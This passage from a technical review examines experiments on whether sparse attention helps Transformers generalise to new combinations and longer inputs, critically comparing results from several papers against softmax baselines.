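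### One softmax head that handles new pairs

To study how attention finds an object, Sikarwar and colleagues built a simpler task, RefEx. The model gets a command such as "red cylinder" and a grid of 36 cells, and must pick the cell that matches. They used a Transformer with one attention layer, one softmax head and no feed-forward network.

The model scored 100% on new combinations. In one test, the training grids never contained a red circle, either as the target or as another object. In another, green squares were never targets in training, though the model reached 100% only after a change to the training data. It also scored 100% on a version with three attributes, including "small" and "big", even though size is relative to the other objects in the grid. Commands that relate two objects to each other needed a second layer, as one would expect if each layer can look up one object.

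The model is small enough for its calculation to be written out. Each cell's final score is

2 + the sum over all tokens of (attention weight × s)

where s is a fixed number for each token that says how much it adds. For the other cells of the grid, either the weight or s is very small, so they contribute almost nothing. For the two command words, the product is large when the word matches the cell's own colour or shape. A red cylinder gets two large terms, a blue cylinder or a red circle gets one, and a green square gets none.

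The irrelevant cells do matter in one way, because softmax weights add up to 1. Suppose a matching word has an attention score of 3 and every other token has a score of 0 (invented numbers). With 36 cells and two command words, the two words together get 0.527 of the weight for the red cylinder, 0.369 for the blue cylinder and 0.053 for the green square. If s is 1 for command words and 0 for cells, the red cylinder has the highest output. If all the cells instead had a weight of exactly zero, the command words would share the whole weight in every case, and the output would be an average of their two s values. An average never exceeds the larger of the two values, so the red cylinder could no longer have a higher output than both the blue cylinder and the red circle.

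So this head needs to put some weight on tokens that add nothing. A sparse head could do the same job if it learned to leave some weight on such a token, or if its weights did not have to add up to 1, as with soft thresholding. But removing every irrelevant token would stop the head from working.

The task is easier in one respect than it would be with photographs, because each cell's vector gives colour, shape and size as separate entries. Sikarwar and colleagues list this among the limits of their work.

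### A circuit that keeps position and content apart

Another way to improve softmax Transformers is to train them directly to compose. Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a model on a stream of many small artificial languages, so that it had to work out the rules of each one from a few examples. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, examined the internal workings of a small Transformer of this kind to see how it composes.

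Their model has two encoder layers and two decoder layers, each with eight softmax heads. Every problem, or episode, gives a few definitions and then a question. An example:

- A = red, B = blue, D = pink
- B S D = pink blue pink
- Question: A S B

The symbol S stands for a function that reorders its arguments. In the worked example, the output is the colour of the third symbol, then the first, then the third again, so A S B gives blue, red, blue. After 10,000 training episodes, the model answered 94% of 2,000 new episodes correctly.

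Tang and colleagues traced this to a chain of attention heads that works in three steps:

1. In the worked example, each colour on the right attends to its own symbol on the left and picks up that symbol's place. "Pink" came from D, so it picks up "third".
2. The symbols in the definitions attend to their copies in the question and pick up their places there, and the colours then attend to the symbols. "Blue" belongs to B, which is third in the question, so "blue" also picks up "third".
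3. The decoder reads the worked example from left to right. At "pink" it finds the label "third", looks for the colour whose place in the question is third, and outputs "blue".

The model handles places and colours separately and matches one to the other, so it never needs to learn what S does in general. Tang and colleagues checked this by swapping the place labels of two symbols inside the network. As expected, the final head's attention moved from the correct colour to the swapped one, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. The drop was limited because other heads do much the same work. Random shuffles of the labels had no such effect. A second model, with more layers and fewer heads, scored 96% and contained a similar circuit.

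This result bears directly on the third step of the argument against softmax, that dense weights make a part's representation change with whatever else is in the input. Every token in this model has a positive weight at every head, yet the model keeps a token's identity separate enough from its position to combine the two in new ways. Tang and colleagues did not vary the attention function, so a sparse version might have learned faster or scored above 94%.

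The circuit also fails when the function symbol moves to the front. If A S B becomes S A B, accuracy drops to chance, because the model always treats the second symbol as the function. Exact zeros in the attention weights would not fix this, because the error is in the scores. The 94% figure comes from test episodes generated by the same random procedure as the training episodes, so each has a new set of definitions but no new kind of rule.

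### Large language models

*A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) reports the clearest negative finding for large models, a 2023 conclusion that GPT models solved compositional tasks by matching pieces of the problem to familiar patterns, without any general skill at composing. In 2022, Sikarwar and colleagues had found that GPT-3 and Codex, OpenAI's language and coding models of the time, still fell short on their grid tasks. Models have since become far better at long chains of reasoning, and much of that progress came in models that still used softmax attention. The early results are therefore weak evidence of what softmax prevents.

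High scores from today's models do not settle whether Transformers can handle new combinations. Researchers can call a combination new only if they know what was in the training data, which is rarely possible for a model trained on a large part of the internet, where a phrase like "red key" certainly appears. *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023) therefore trained its models on a synthetic domain, where the researchers decide which combinations to leave out.

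## Experiments with sparse attention on new combinations

Few experiments both withhold chosen combinations from training and use attention that can assign weights of exactly zero. Chen and colleagues ran the most direct ones. On rule combinations missing from the training data, their sparse model beat a standard Transformer by 18 percentage points. But their model also differed from the Transformer in a second way, and none of their experiments fully separates the effects of the two changes. Related work also gives reasons for caution about the benefit of sparsity. In one study, sparsity helped only when the model handled an object's colour and shape separately, and another study improved results on new combinations while keeping softmax.

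### Attention as a sparse code

Chen and colleagues start from sparse coding, which rebuilds a signal as a weighted sum of a few patterns, called atoms, from a large collection called a dictionary. In their illustration, the dictionary has ten atoms and a panel has four places. A panel with shape 6, two empty places and shape 4 becomes a table of four rows and ten columns, with one nonzero number in each row. Nine panels make a table of 36 rows, and a rule for arranging shapes appears as a pattern in that table.

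They then describe attention in the same terms. The keys act as an "encoding dictionary", and comparing a query with them gives the weights. The values act as a "decoding dictionary", and the weights combine them into the output. This relabelling leaves the arithmetic unchanged and fits softmax attention just as well. It also stretches the original idea, because both dictionaries come from the input. A puzzle of 36 tokens gives each dictionary 36 atoms, which change from puzzle to puzzle.

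The actual changes are soft thresholding, which replaces softmax and can set weights to exactly zero, and a step called coefficient transfer. In a puzzle with eight visible panels and one blank panel, the transfer step computes:

new weights for the blank panel = its own weights + λ₁ × (weights for panel 1) + … + λ₈ × (weights for panel 8)

Each layer learns its own numbers λ₁ to λ₈ during training, and they stay the same for every puzzle. The weights of the visible panels do not change.

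The formula limits what "transferring a rule" can mean. An attention output is the weights multiplied by the values, so if the blank panel's own weights are all zero, its output is the sum of the visible panels' outputs, each multiplied by its λ. For example, if λ₇ and λ₈ are 0.5 and the rest are zero, the result is the average of the outputs for panels 7 and 8. Since the λs cannot adapt to a particular puzzle, the layer's outputs for the visible panels must already encode the rule. In a deeper model this holds only for the first layer, because the blank panel is no longer blank after that.

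### A toy task that softmax could not do

Chen and colleagues first tested the method on invented puzzles with three rows of three panels. Each panel is a black-and-white image of 8 × 8 pixels with four places, and a place is either empty or holds one of 16 small shapes. Each row uses three shapes, A, B and C. In the training puzzles, the panels of a row follow this pattern, with a dash for an empty place:

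- (A, –, –, B), then (B, –, –, C), then (C, –, –, A)

The test puzzles move the same cycle to the other two places:

- (–, A, B, –), then (–, B, C, –), then (–, C, A, –)

The model has one attention layer with one head and no feed-forward network, and it must generate the ninth panel from the other eight. The softmax version produced blurry pictures even for the training pattern and failed on the new one. The version with soft thresholding and transfer generated the correct panel in both cases. Chen and colleagues show example pictures but give no scores.

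Softmax turns a blank query into a plain average, so the softmax model can only draw the same patch four times. The right answer always has two empty places and two different shapes, so the model could not do the task even under the training rule. Its failure on the new rule therefore does not measure its ability to recombine anything.

Zeros alone do not explain the sparse version's success, because without transfer it would output nothing for the blank panel. The experiments lack a comparison with softmax plus transfer, which would have shown how much harm the leftover average does.

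### Rule combinations missing from training

S-RAVEN is a better test because it uses full Transformers and withholds combinations from training. Simon Schug and colleagues introduced it as a symbolic version of Raven's Progressive Matrices, the intelligence test in which people work out the missing panel of a 3 × 3 grid. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes each panel as a list of numbers. A different rule governs each position, and an answer is correct only if every number is right.

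Chen and colleagues used four features per puzzle, each following one of eight possible rules. They reserved 25% of the rule combinations for testing and ran each experiment three times. The accuracy of their model on the reserved combinations, in per cent, was as follows:

| Layers | 10 million training tasks | 20 million | 40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 63.1 ± 2.8 | 73.9 ± 3.8 | 76.3 ± 2.1 |
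| 8 | 72.6 ± 3.9 | 78.2 ± 3.9 | 82.7 ± 2.5 |

With four layers and 40 million tasks, a standard Transformer scored 58.1 ± 1.4%. The sparse model scored higher with a quarter of the data.

One wrong number makes the whole answer wrong, so the gap in whole-puzzle accuracy is larger than the gap on each feature. If errors on the four features were independent, whole-puzzle accuracies of 58.1% and 76.3% would correspond to 87.3% and 93.5% on each feature. *A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) found a more extreme case when it trained Transformers on puzzles with one rule left out. On one layout, accuracy was 96.88% for individual tokens but only 45.31% for final answers. Leaving out a rule is also a harder test than leaving out a combination, because the model has never seen one of the parts.

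The most informative comparison in the S-RAVEN results is with HYLA (Hypernetwork Linear Attention), which scored 73.2 ± 0.6% in the same setting. Schug and colleagues proposed it along with S-RAVEN. According to Zhao and colleagues, it encourages compositional generalisation by strengthening a resemblance between attention and a hypernetwork, a network that produces the parameters of another network. Linear attention leaves out the softmax and has no step that sets weights to zero. HYLA still gained 15.1 points over the standard Transformer, while the sparse model gained 18.2. Most of the improvement therefore did not require exact zeros, and the remaining 3.1 points are not much larger than the variation between the sparse model's runs.

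Zhao and colleagues compared HYLA with softmax on S-RAVEN puzzles of varying difficulty, using models whose feed-forward layers differed from those of Chen and colleagues. With only two features per puzzle, HYLA did no better than softmax on held-out combinations and sometimes did worse. On harder puzzles it was clearly better. An advantage over softmax on this benchmark may therefore depend on how many rules a puzzle combines, and Chen and colleagues tested only puzzles with four.

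Chen and colleagues also do not fully describe the standard Transformer in their comparison. All their S-RAVEN models applied root-mean-square normalisation, which rescales a group of numbers to a typical size of one, to the attention activations. They do not say whether this step came before the softmax, after it or in its place. If it replaced the softmax, the model would be a poor baseline for a claim about softmax.

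Another experiment varied how the model computed its two dictionaries, using four layers and 20 million tasks. The version without ReLU scored 71.7%. Applying ReLU to the encoding dictionary raised the score to 72.3%, applying it to the decoding dictionary raised it to 72.9%, and applying it to both raised it to 73.6%. The scores span 1.9 points, half the ± 3.8 in the main results for this setting, so chance could explain their order. All four versions kept the sparse weights, and a softmax version would have been more useful.

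### Drawing the missing panel

RAVEN is the picture version of the test. Models normally choose the missing panel from eight candidates, but Chen and colleagues made their models generate it, so they could not succeed by elimination. They kept only puzzles with objects in a 2 × 2 layout and removed random changes of rotation and colour, so that each puzzle had exactly one right answer. The models had four layers and used 36 tokens, four for each panel.

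This test includes a version of the sparse model without transfer, so it comes closest to an ablation of the zeros. Chen and colleagues scored each drawing by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the average error is smaller, and counted how many drawings passed each of three thresholds. The standard Transformer did about as well as the sparse model at the lower thresholds, but almost none of its drawings scored above 40. Chen and colleagues give the sparse model's share above 40 as "over 30%" in one place and "around 40%" in another. They report that transfer improved the results further, but show this only in a plot.

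A PSNR of 40 is very demanding. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it requires a mean squared error below 0.0001. A single completely wrong pixel in a 40 × 40 drawing gives an error of 1/1,600, or about 0.0006, and a PSNR of 32. Sixteen such pixels give a PSNR of 20, the lowest threshold. The gap above 40 therefore shows that the sparse model produced many more nearly perfect drawings, but a slightly blurred drawing with the right objects in the right places would also fall below 40. Chen and colleagues say that the standard Transformer often put objects in the wrong places, and their examples show this, but they don't count such errors separately from blur. All the models failed on some of the hardest puzzles.

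The description of the RAVEN test also doesn't mention holding out any rule combinations, whereas the description of the S-RAVEN test does. The pictures may be evidence of how well a model learned the task and how sharply it draws, more than of whether it can recombine rules.

The comparisons that Chen and colleagues report leave the same gap in each test:

| Test | Standard Transformer | Sparse weights only | Sparse weights and transfer | Softmax and transfer |
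|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy puzzles | reported | missing | reported | missing |
| S-RAVEN | reported | missing | reported | missing |
| RAVEN | reported | reported | reported | missing |

A controlled comparison of softmax, top-k and α-entmax in otherwise identical models, like that of Ram and colleagues, would help to fill the gap if it tested the models on S-RAVEN's held-out combinations.

Chen and colleagues also did not report accuracy at each threshold on RAVEN, only the share of zeros. With 36 tokens, the threshold that produced about 90% zeros left each query with 3.4 tokens on average, and the one that produced 99.4% left it with 0.2, so most queries kept nothing. A peak in accuracy at a moderate threshold, with lower accuracy at both ends, would have been good evidence that the zeros themselves mattered.

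A third image test, the Im-promptu benchmark, gave much smaller gains. In it, a model must build a new image by analogy with example images. Chen and colleagues changed the attention layer of an existing model designed to represent scenes as separate objects. Its mean squared error fell from 4.36 to 4.31 on simple 3D shapes (about 1%), from 4.77 to 4.42 on cartoon faces (about 7%) and from 37.54 to 36.23 on scenes with several objects (about 3%). These results have no error margins. Sparse attention may have less to contribute here because the model already separates objects.

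They also added the method to Llama-7B, a pre-trained language model, but those benchmarks did not test withheld combinations.

### What the transfer proof leaves out

The proof by Chen and colleagues that suitable λs exist makes three assumptions:

- The values of the input tokens are sufficient to build the answer.
- The layer builds its output for each visible panel correctly.
- Every token has a nonzero weight for at least one visible panel.

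The earlier example with a single panel showed that the third assumption is too weak, and adding panels need not help. If two panels have the weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every token has a nonzero weight somewhere, but any weighted sum has the form (a, a, b), so no choice of λs produces (1, 0, 0).

A puzzle with 36 tokens needs 36 weights for each place in the answer, but the step combines the weights of only eight visible panels. The sums therefore span at most eight of the 36 dimensions, so the step can produce almost none of the possible sets of weights. Training may still place the useful ones in that small space, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

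The proof also allows the λs to differ from puzzle to puzzle, but the model uses one fixed set in each layer. So even if every puzzle can be solved with some choice of λs, there may be no single choice that solves them all.

Sparse weights can make recombination easier, but they can also leave tokens uncovered. If each of the eight panels gives nonzero weight to three tokens, they cover at most 24 of the 36, which breaks the third assumption. Dense softmax weights satisfy it automatically. If each panel gave weight to just one token, the conclusion would follow, because a weighted sum could then raise or lower the weight on each token independently. For example, the weights (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) combine into any pair of numbers for the first two tokens. But the eight panels would then cover at most eight of the 36 tokens.

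### Which connections to remove

An earlier experiment separated the effect of sparsity from that of another change more clearly, and found that sparsity alone could fail badly. In *Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning via Induced Model Sparsity*, Spilsbury and Ilin (2022) trained agents to follow instructions such as "go to the red ball" on an 8 × 8 grid containing balls, boxes and keys in six colours. Six of the 18 combinations of colour and object, including the red ball and the blue key, were never goals in training, but every colour and every kind of object appeared in other goals.

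Their "sparse attention" compares vectors for the instruction's words with vectors for the objects' properties, then uses a sigmoid to turn each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. The sparsity comes from an L1 penalty, not from a function that produces exact zeros for each query. The penalty adds the absolute sizes of all the word–property similarities to the training error, which pushes a similarity towards zero unless it helps the model fit the data.

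The second change, factoring, scores an object's colour and type separately. For each cell, the model checks whether the colour and the type each match a word in the instruction, then multiplies the two results. Suppose, for illustration, that a match gives 0.9 and a mismatch 0.1. For "go to the red key", a red key gets 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, a blue key gets 0.09 and a blue ball gets 0.01. The model can therefore score a red key correctly even if it has never had one as a goal.

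Spilsbury and Ilin scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it located the goal. A model that marked the right cell and one wrong cell equally strongly would score 0.67.

| Model | Pairs that were goals in training | Pairs that were not |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network adjusted by the instruction (FiLM) | 0.983 | 0.015 |
| Standard Transformer | 1.000 | 0.799 |
| Sparse penalty only | 0.974 | 0.069 |
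| Factoring only | 0.891 | 0.739 |
| Sparse penalty and factoring | 0.951 | 0.951 |

With the penalty but without factoring, the model represents each object as a whole. Training never requires it to connect the word "blue" with the object "blue key", so the penalty leaves that connection near zero, although the test depends on it. When colour and type are represented separately, the connections absent from training are ones like the link between the word "box" and the colour blue, which should be zero. Without the penalty, some of the factored models learned this false connection. The penalty therefore pushes unseen connections towards zero, which is right only if the model divides its input into suitable parts.

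The table omits the same small model with neither change, so it does not show how much of the drop to 0.069 comes from the penalty and how much from treating objects as wholes. The softmax Transformer did far better than the sparse model without factoring, and its 0.799 is an average over training sets of very different sizes. In the full navigation task, the softmax Transformer handled the unseen pairs fairly well after many demonstrations. Spilsbury and Ilin's full system needed about 50 demonstrations per goal to match the other models' performance with about 2,500, and it kept that level on unseen pairs. A separately trained planning module contributed to this result.

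The environment made factoring easy because it stores each cell's colour and type as separate numbers. Spilsbury and Ilin call this a very strong assumption, and they tested only one task. Softmax can also succeed when the properties are separated. The single softmax head that Sikarwar and colleagues trained on a similar grid task reached 100% on unseen pairs.

The amount of irrelevant input also varies between tasks. *Sparse Masked Attention Policies for Reliable Generalization* (2026) trained game-playing agents whose attention masks out parts of the screen, with a penalty that controls how much they mask. On unseen levels of a dodgeball game, every amount of masking helped, and the paper's explanation is that the screen holds a lot of information that doesn't affect the right move. In a maze game, masking helped only a little. Unseen levels rearrange familiar elements but may also differ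 from the training levels in other ways, so these results support the idea that ignoring irrelevant input helps, but they don't show that it helps agents recombine known parts.

### Too few active parts

Sparsity can also apply to a model's feed-forward networks. A mixture-of-experts model has several such networks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. This doesn't change how attention mixes information between tokens, but it tests a related idea, that using only a few specialised parts at a time helps a model recombine what it has learned.

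Zhao and colleagues trained Transformers with eight experts per layer on S-RAVEN, varying both the number of rules per puzzle and the number of active experts. They too held out 25% of the rule combinations. Models with one active expert did worst on these combinations at every difficulty. Models with two, a common choice in practice, did about as well as those with more on easy puzzles but fell behind on hard ones. From four rules upward, the best number of active experts rose roughly in line with the number of rules. A very small, fixed number of active experts may therefore be too few when a puzzle combines many rules, and the same concern applies to top-k attention with a fixed k.

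The evidence from language models is weaker. The experiment used Mixtral, an open model that normally uses two of its eight experts, and changed that number only during text generation. GPT-4 then graded whether the text showed several requested language skills at once. When the prompt asked for four skills, the average share shown was 0 with two experts and 0.75 with four experts. But the error margins are consistent with only five test cases per setting, and the results for three and eight experts are identical in every number, which suggests a copying mistake. The model also wasn't trained to run with a different number of experts, and with three it earned no full marks even for a single skill.

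Zhao and colleagues also offer a formula for the best number of experts. With T experts in total, k of them active, N basic tasks, m training examples and a number d for the complexity of the router, they model the error as growing with

N²/k + √( (N × k × d / m) × ln(T/k) )

They conclude that the best k lies between one expert and all of them. The formula does not support this, because its minimum is always at full activation (k = T). There the logarithm is zero, so the second term disappears, and the first term is at its smallest. With eight experts and four tasks, for example, the first term falls from 16 for one active expert to 2 for eight. They also prove a separate bound that grows with k and could justify an intermediate value, but it compares training data with new data from the same distribution, so it does not cover withheld combinations.

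### Recombining with dense weights

In *Compositional Attention*, Mittal, Raparthy and colleagues (2021) give a different explanation of what stops a Transformer from recombining its knowledge. In each standard head, the queries and keys search for the relevant token, and the values determine which information to retrieve from it. The limitation they identify is that a head always pairs the same search with the same retrieval.

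Suppose one head finds an object by colour and reads its shape, while another finds an object by shape and reads its location. To answer "Where is the red object?", the model must find an object by colour and read its location. It has learned both operations but cannot combine them, so it needs a third head that learns both again.

Mittal and colleagues let the model pair each search with any retrieval. Each search uses softmax over the tokens as usual. The layer then applies every retrieval to the result, and a second softmax weights the outputs. Four searches and four retrievals allow 16 pairings, compared with four in a standard layer with four heads. Both softmaxes keep every weight above zero, so the second adds more dense mixing.

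Mittal and colleagues tested compositional attention on sets of objects described by numbers. For each object, the model must find the closest other object on one feature and report another feature of it. A label on the first object specifies which feature to report. When the task includes several searches, the labels can occur in many combinations. They trained one-layer models of similar size on some combinations and tested them on the rest. Compositional attention had a lower error than standard attention on the unseen combinations, and the retrievals it selected changed with the combination, as they should. It also had a lower error on combinations seen in training, so part of its advantage may come from learning the task better.

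Adding retrievals did not always improve accuracy. On questions about pairs of objects in simple images, a standard Transformer with four heads scored 84.4%. Compositional attention with four searches scored 86.8% when it had one retrieval, 89.8% with three and 84.9% with four. Mittal and colleagues note that nothing forces the retrievals to differ, and they suggest limiting each search to a few of them in future work, which would be a form of sparsity over operations instead of tokens.

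They also ran the SCAN length test with training outputs of up to 26 actions. Their standard Transformer scored 11%, and their best version with compositional attention scored 34%. The softmax Transformer of Csordás and colleagues scored 100% at the same cutoff. The 89-point gap between 11% and 100% therefore came from settings other than the attention mechanism, and it is almost four times the 23-point gain from compositional attention.

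## Experiments with sparse attention on longer inputs

Sparse attention gets its best results on inputs longer than any in training. In one lookup task, a small Transformer with exact zeros scored 95.3% at about a thousand times its training length, while softmax scored 3%. But the best sparse models differ from softmax in more than the zeros, since some also learn how strongly to scale their attention scores and others measure distance in a new way. Position encoding can matter more than either.

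### Finding the largest item

Veličković and colleagues tested softmax for dispersion with a task that needs only one attention head. Each item in a list has a random priority between 0 and 1 and belongs to one of ten classes. The model has to name the class of the item with the highest priority. It trained on lists of 5 to 16 items and scored 98.6% on lists of 16. On longer lists its accuracy fell to 53.8% at 1,024 items and 12.4% at 16,384, where guessing would score 10%.

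Longer lists are harder because the highest priorities are closer together, as well as because of dispersion. The average gap between the top two priorities is 1/(n + 1) for n items, which is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. Suppose a head's scores are ten times the priorities, and the priorities are evenly spaced. With 16 items, softmax gives the top item 46% of the weight and sparsemax gives it 81%. With 16,384 items, softmax gives it 0.06%, while sparsemax gives it 3.5% and divides the rest among 56 others. Longer lists therefore require finer distinctions as well as the ability to ignore irrelevant items, and exact zeros directly help only with ignoring items.

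Setting the temperature to zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring item, but on a long list that may be the wrong one. Veličković and colleagues tried a compromise they call adaptive temperature. They collected lists on which the right item did not have the highest score, and found the temperature that gave the right item the most weight. Suppose the right item scores 1.9, one wrong item scores 2 and 100 others score 0. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raises the right item's weight from 5.9% to 39%, because the 100 low-scoring items lose weight. Lowering it further to 0.1 cuts the right item's weight to 27%, because more weight moves to the item that scores 2.

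They fitted a formula to these best temperatures:

temperature = 1 / (−1.791 + 4.917H − 2.3H² + 0.481H³ − 0.037H⁴)

Here H is the entropy of the ordinary softmax weights. The head computes its weights once, measures H, and computes them again at the new temperature. An entropy of 2, for example, gives a temperature of 0.48. If the formula gives a temperature above 1, the head keeps its original weights. The model needs no retraining.

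| Items in the list | Softmax | Softmax with adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 128 | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

These are averages over ten training runs. The gains are statistically significant from 64 items upwards, but none exceeds 3.9 points. The formula may be one reason the gains are small. Its correction switches off at an entropy of about 6, which is the entropy of about 400 equally weighted items, so it can't help a head that has spread its weight over thousands of items.

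Adaptive temperature did better in a larger model. Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on CLRS-Text, a benchmark of thirty standard algorithms, such as sorting a list or searching a graph, that a model carries out in text. Changing the temperature only after training did not work, because the inputs contain decimal numbers that span several tokens, and a head that focuses on one token misses the rest of the number. They then used the same formula during fine-tuning, so that the model could adjust its queries and keys to it. The resulting model beat ordinary softmax on nearly all thirty algorithms, at problem sizes inside and outside the training range. The exceptions included heapsort, bubble sort and Kruskal's algorithm for spanning trees, whose long inputs go furthest beyond the lengths used to fit the formula. The model's attention weights were all still above zero, so a softmax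 model can improve on longer problems just by controlling how sharp its attention is.

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* repeated the largest-item test with sparse functions. At 4,096 items the results were:

| Attention function | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Softmax, standard temperature | 24.1% |
| Softmax, temperature 0.0004 | 43.4% |
| Scalable-Softmax (scores scaled by ln n) | 44.7% |
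| Top-k with k = 2 | 48.3% |
| α-entmax, α = 1.5 | 36.8% |
| α-entmax, α = 16 | 53.4% |
| ASEntmax, γ = 1 | 44.5% |
| ASEntmax, γ = 3 | 62.7% |

Softmax with a very low temperature beat α-entmax at its usual setting of α = 1.5. Raising α to 16 helped because the highest-scoring token then takes all the weight once its score exceeds the next highest by 1/(α − 1), or about 0.07, compared with 2 at α = 1.5. Values above 16 did worse, which the paper attributes to the weights collapsing onto one token and leaving no gradient to learn from.

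ASEntmax with γ = 1 did no better than Scalable-Softmax, which also scales with the logarithm of the length but has no zeros. Accuracy rose to 62.7% with γ = 3. Between 16 and 4,096 items, (ln n)^γ grows 3-fold when γ is 1 and 27-fold when it is 3, and the faster growth makes up for more of the shrinking gap between the top two items. The researchers fixed γ by hand in this test, and accuracy fell to 45.9% with γ = 4. The paper has no result for softmax with γ = 3, so it is unknown how much of the 62.7% depends on exact zeros.

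### Recall, reversal, copying and sorting

The Transformers in the paper's other main tests have 2 to 10 million parameters and were trained on sequences of 32 to 64 tokens. In the recall task, the input is a list of key–value pairs, and the model must return the values for four keys. Keys and values have two tokens each. An input of 64 tokens holds about 10 pairs and one of 65,536 tokens about 10,500, but only four pairs are relevant at any length, which suits sparse attention well. The other tasks are to reverse, copy or sort a string of tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 32.

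An answer counts only if every token is right. The paper also tested softmax with the same learned scaling as ASEntmax, which makes it possible to separate scaling from zeros. These are the results for recall, reversal and sorting:

| Task and length | Softmax | Softmax with learned scaling | α-entmax, no scaling | ASEntmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, 256 × training length | 80.2% | 85.2% | 66.8% | 99.0% |
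| Recall, 1,024 × | 3.0% | 21.7% | 9.3% | 95.3% |
| Reversal, 2 × | 0% | 62.4% | 86.0% | 99.8% |
| Reversal, 4 × | 0% | 0% | 28.5% | 96.4% |
| Sorting, 2 × | 0% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Sorting, 4 × | 0% | 9.4% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Sorting, 8 × | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the recall task, sparse attention without scaling lowered accuracy at 256 times the training length. Scaling without sparse attention raised it by only 5 points, and using both raised it by 19. At 1,024 times the training length, accuracy stayed below 22% with either change alone but reached 95.3% with both. So the two changes seem to depend on each other in this task. A sparse head with the wrong scale may remove a token it needs or keep too many, and a well-scaled softmax head still gives some weight to ten thousand wrong keys.

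Setting some attention weights to zero helped more on reversal, where α-entmax without scaling beat softmax with scaling at both lengths. Top-k attention with k = 32 beat unscaled α-entmax, reaching 57.0% at 4 times the training length.

The results were different for copying. At 64 times the training length, plain softmax scored 85.5%, softmax with learned scaling 72.8%, ASEntmax 86.6% and Scalable-Softmax 95.8%. Every ASEntmax head learned a negative γ, which spreads attention more widely on long inputs. The paper concludes that copying needs less sparsity. A head that copies a long string apparently benefits from attending to many positions.

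The copying results for α-entmax without scaling are unreliable. The paper gives its accuracy as 100%, 99.0%, 86.0%, 28.5% and 0.2% at successively greater lengths, and the same five numbers appear for reversal, although the lengths differ. One row must be a transcription error, but the appendix repeats both, so it doesn't show which is wrong. Results with ALiBi in every head suggest that accuracy does fall sharply on longer inputs for both tasks. On copying, α-entmax fell from 96.6% at 4 times the training length to 14.6% at 8 times, and on reversal from 78.5% at twice the length to 0% at 4 times.

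The paper also has two smaller errors. The text gives ASEntmax 96.4% on recall at 256 times the training length, but both tables give 99.0%. The main table shows top-k attention with k = 32 falling to 6.2% on recall at 4 times the training length, but the appendix puts this drop at 16 times and gives an accuracy of 99.9% at 4 times.

These figures all come from the best model for each method, chosen from runs with three random seeds and several learning rates. For most tasks, the researchers also decided when to stop training by testing on inputs 8 times as long as those used in training. Every method had the same advantage, but the results show each method's best performance rather than its typical performance, and the differences have no error margins.

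Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, provide a partial replication, though two of them also worked on ASEntmax. They relate attention to a statistical method that predicts a value by averaging known values, weighted by a function of distance called a kernel. Softmax corresponds to a Gaussian kernel, whose bell curve never reaches zero. α-entmax with α = 1.5 corresponds to a kernel that falls to zero at a distance determined by the scores. Santos and colleagues repeated the recall, reversal and sorting tests in Memory Mosaics, a relative of the Transformer that uses this averaging explicitly, and gave it no position encoding. The Gaussian version got worse as inputs grew, top-k did poorly, and kernels of the α-entmax type did best on the longer inputs.

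Top-k attention can also work on very long inputs when the task suits a small k. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Hierarchical Sparse Attention Models* (2025) studied models that select chunks of text to attend to. At 32 million tokens, a model trained to select 8 chunks did substantially better than one trained to select 64. Selecting 64 chunks from a short training text comes close to attending to everything. The models extrapolated to 8,000 times the training length after training on texts of about 4,000 tokens, but not at all after training on texts of 1,000. Short texts contain few chunks to reject, so a model may get little training in which chunks to select.

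### Position encoding and training

Changing the position encoding sometimes had a larger effect than changing the attention function. On recall, softmax scored 3.1% at twice the training length with rotary encoding, a common method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Softmax scored 80.2% at 256 times the training length with the mixed scheme used for the results above, in which half the heads use ALiBi and the rest have no position term. With rotary encoding, ASEntmax scored 66.9% at twice the training length and 0.8% at 4 times, so its exact zeros did little to make up for an encoding that fails on longer inputs.

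The mixed scheme also accounts for softmax's poor results on sorting. Softmax with no position encoding scored 97.6% at twice the training length and 46.6% at 4 times, while softmax with the mixed scheme scored 0% at both. At 4 times, the best sparse model therefore leads softmax by 33 points when softmax has no position encoding, compared with 80 when it uses the mixed scheme. Sorting doesn't depend on a token's position in the input, so a preference for nearby tokens may only hurt accuracy.

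Two simpler tasks were to name the token two places back and to count how many times the current token had already occurred in its run. With the mixed scheme, every attention function scored 100% on both tasks at all tested lengths, except that Scalable-Softmax dropped by at most 0.2 points. ALiBi directs a head to nearby tokens, which are all these tasks need.

Training also affects how well models handle longer texts. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) trained softmax language models of 400 million parameters on texts of about 2,000 tokens and tested them on longer ones throughout training. With weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, performance on longer texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined. Without it, performance peaked at about 44,000 steps. Dropout reduced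 the decline, but only if the model applied it after normalisation and just before each layer's first matrix multiplication. Models can therefore overfit to the length of their training texts, as they can to the examples themselves.

Differences in training procedure complicate comparisons between the experiments. Veličković and colleagues used a penalty much like weight decay in the largest-item test. The ASEntmax experiments used neither weight decay nor dropout, and after reaching 100% at familiar lengths, the models needed much more training before they could handle longer inputs. A softmax baseline might score many points higher or lower under another procedure.

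### Removing tokens or counting distance differently

Opper and colleagues tested TRA, which drops low-scoring keys before it counts distance, on tasks that require finding either the right token and then its neighbour, or the most recent of several tokens. The models had four layers with four heads each, and the results are averages over four runs.

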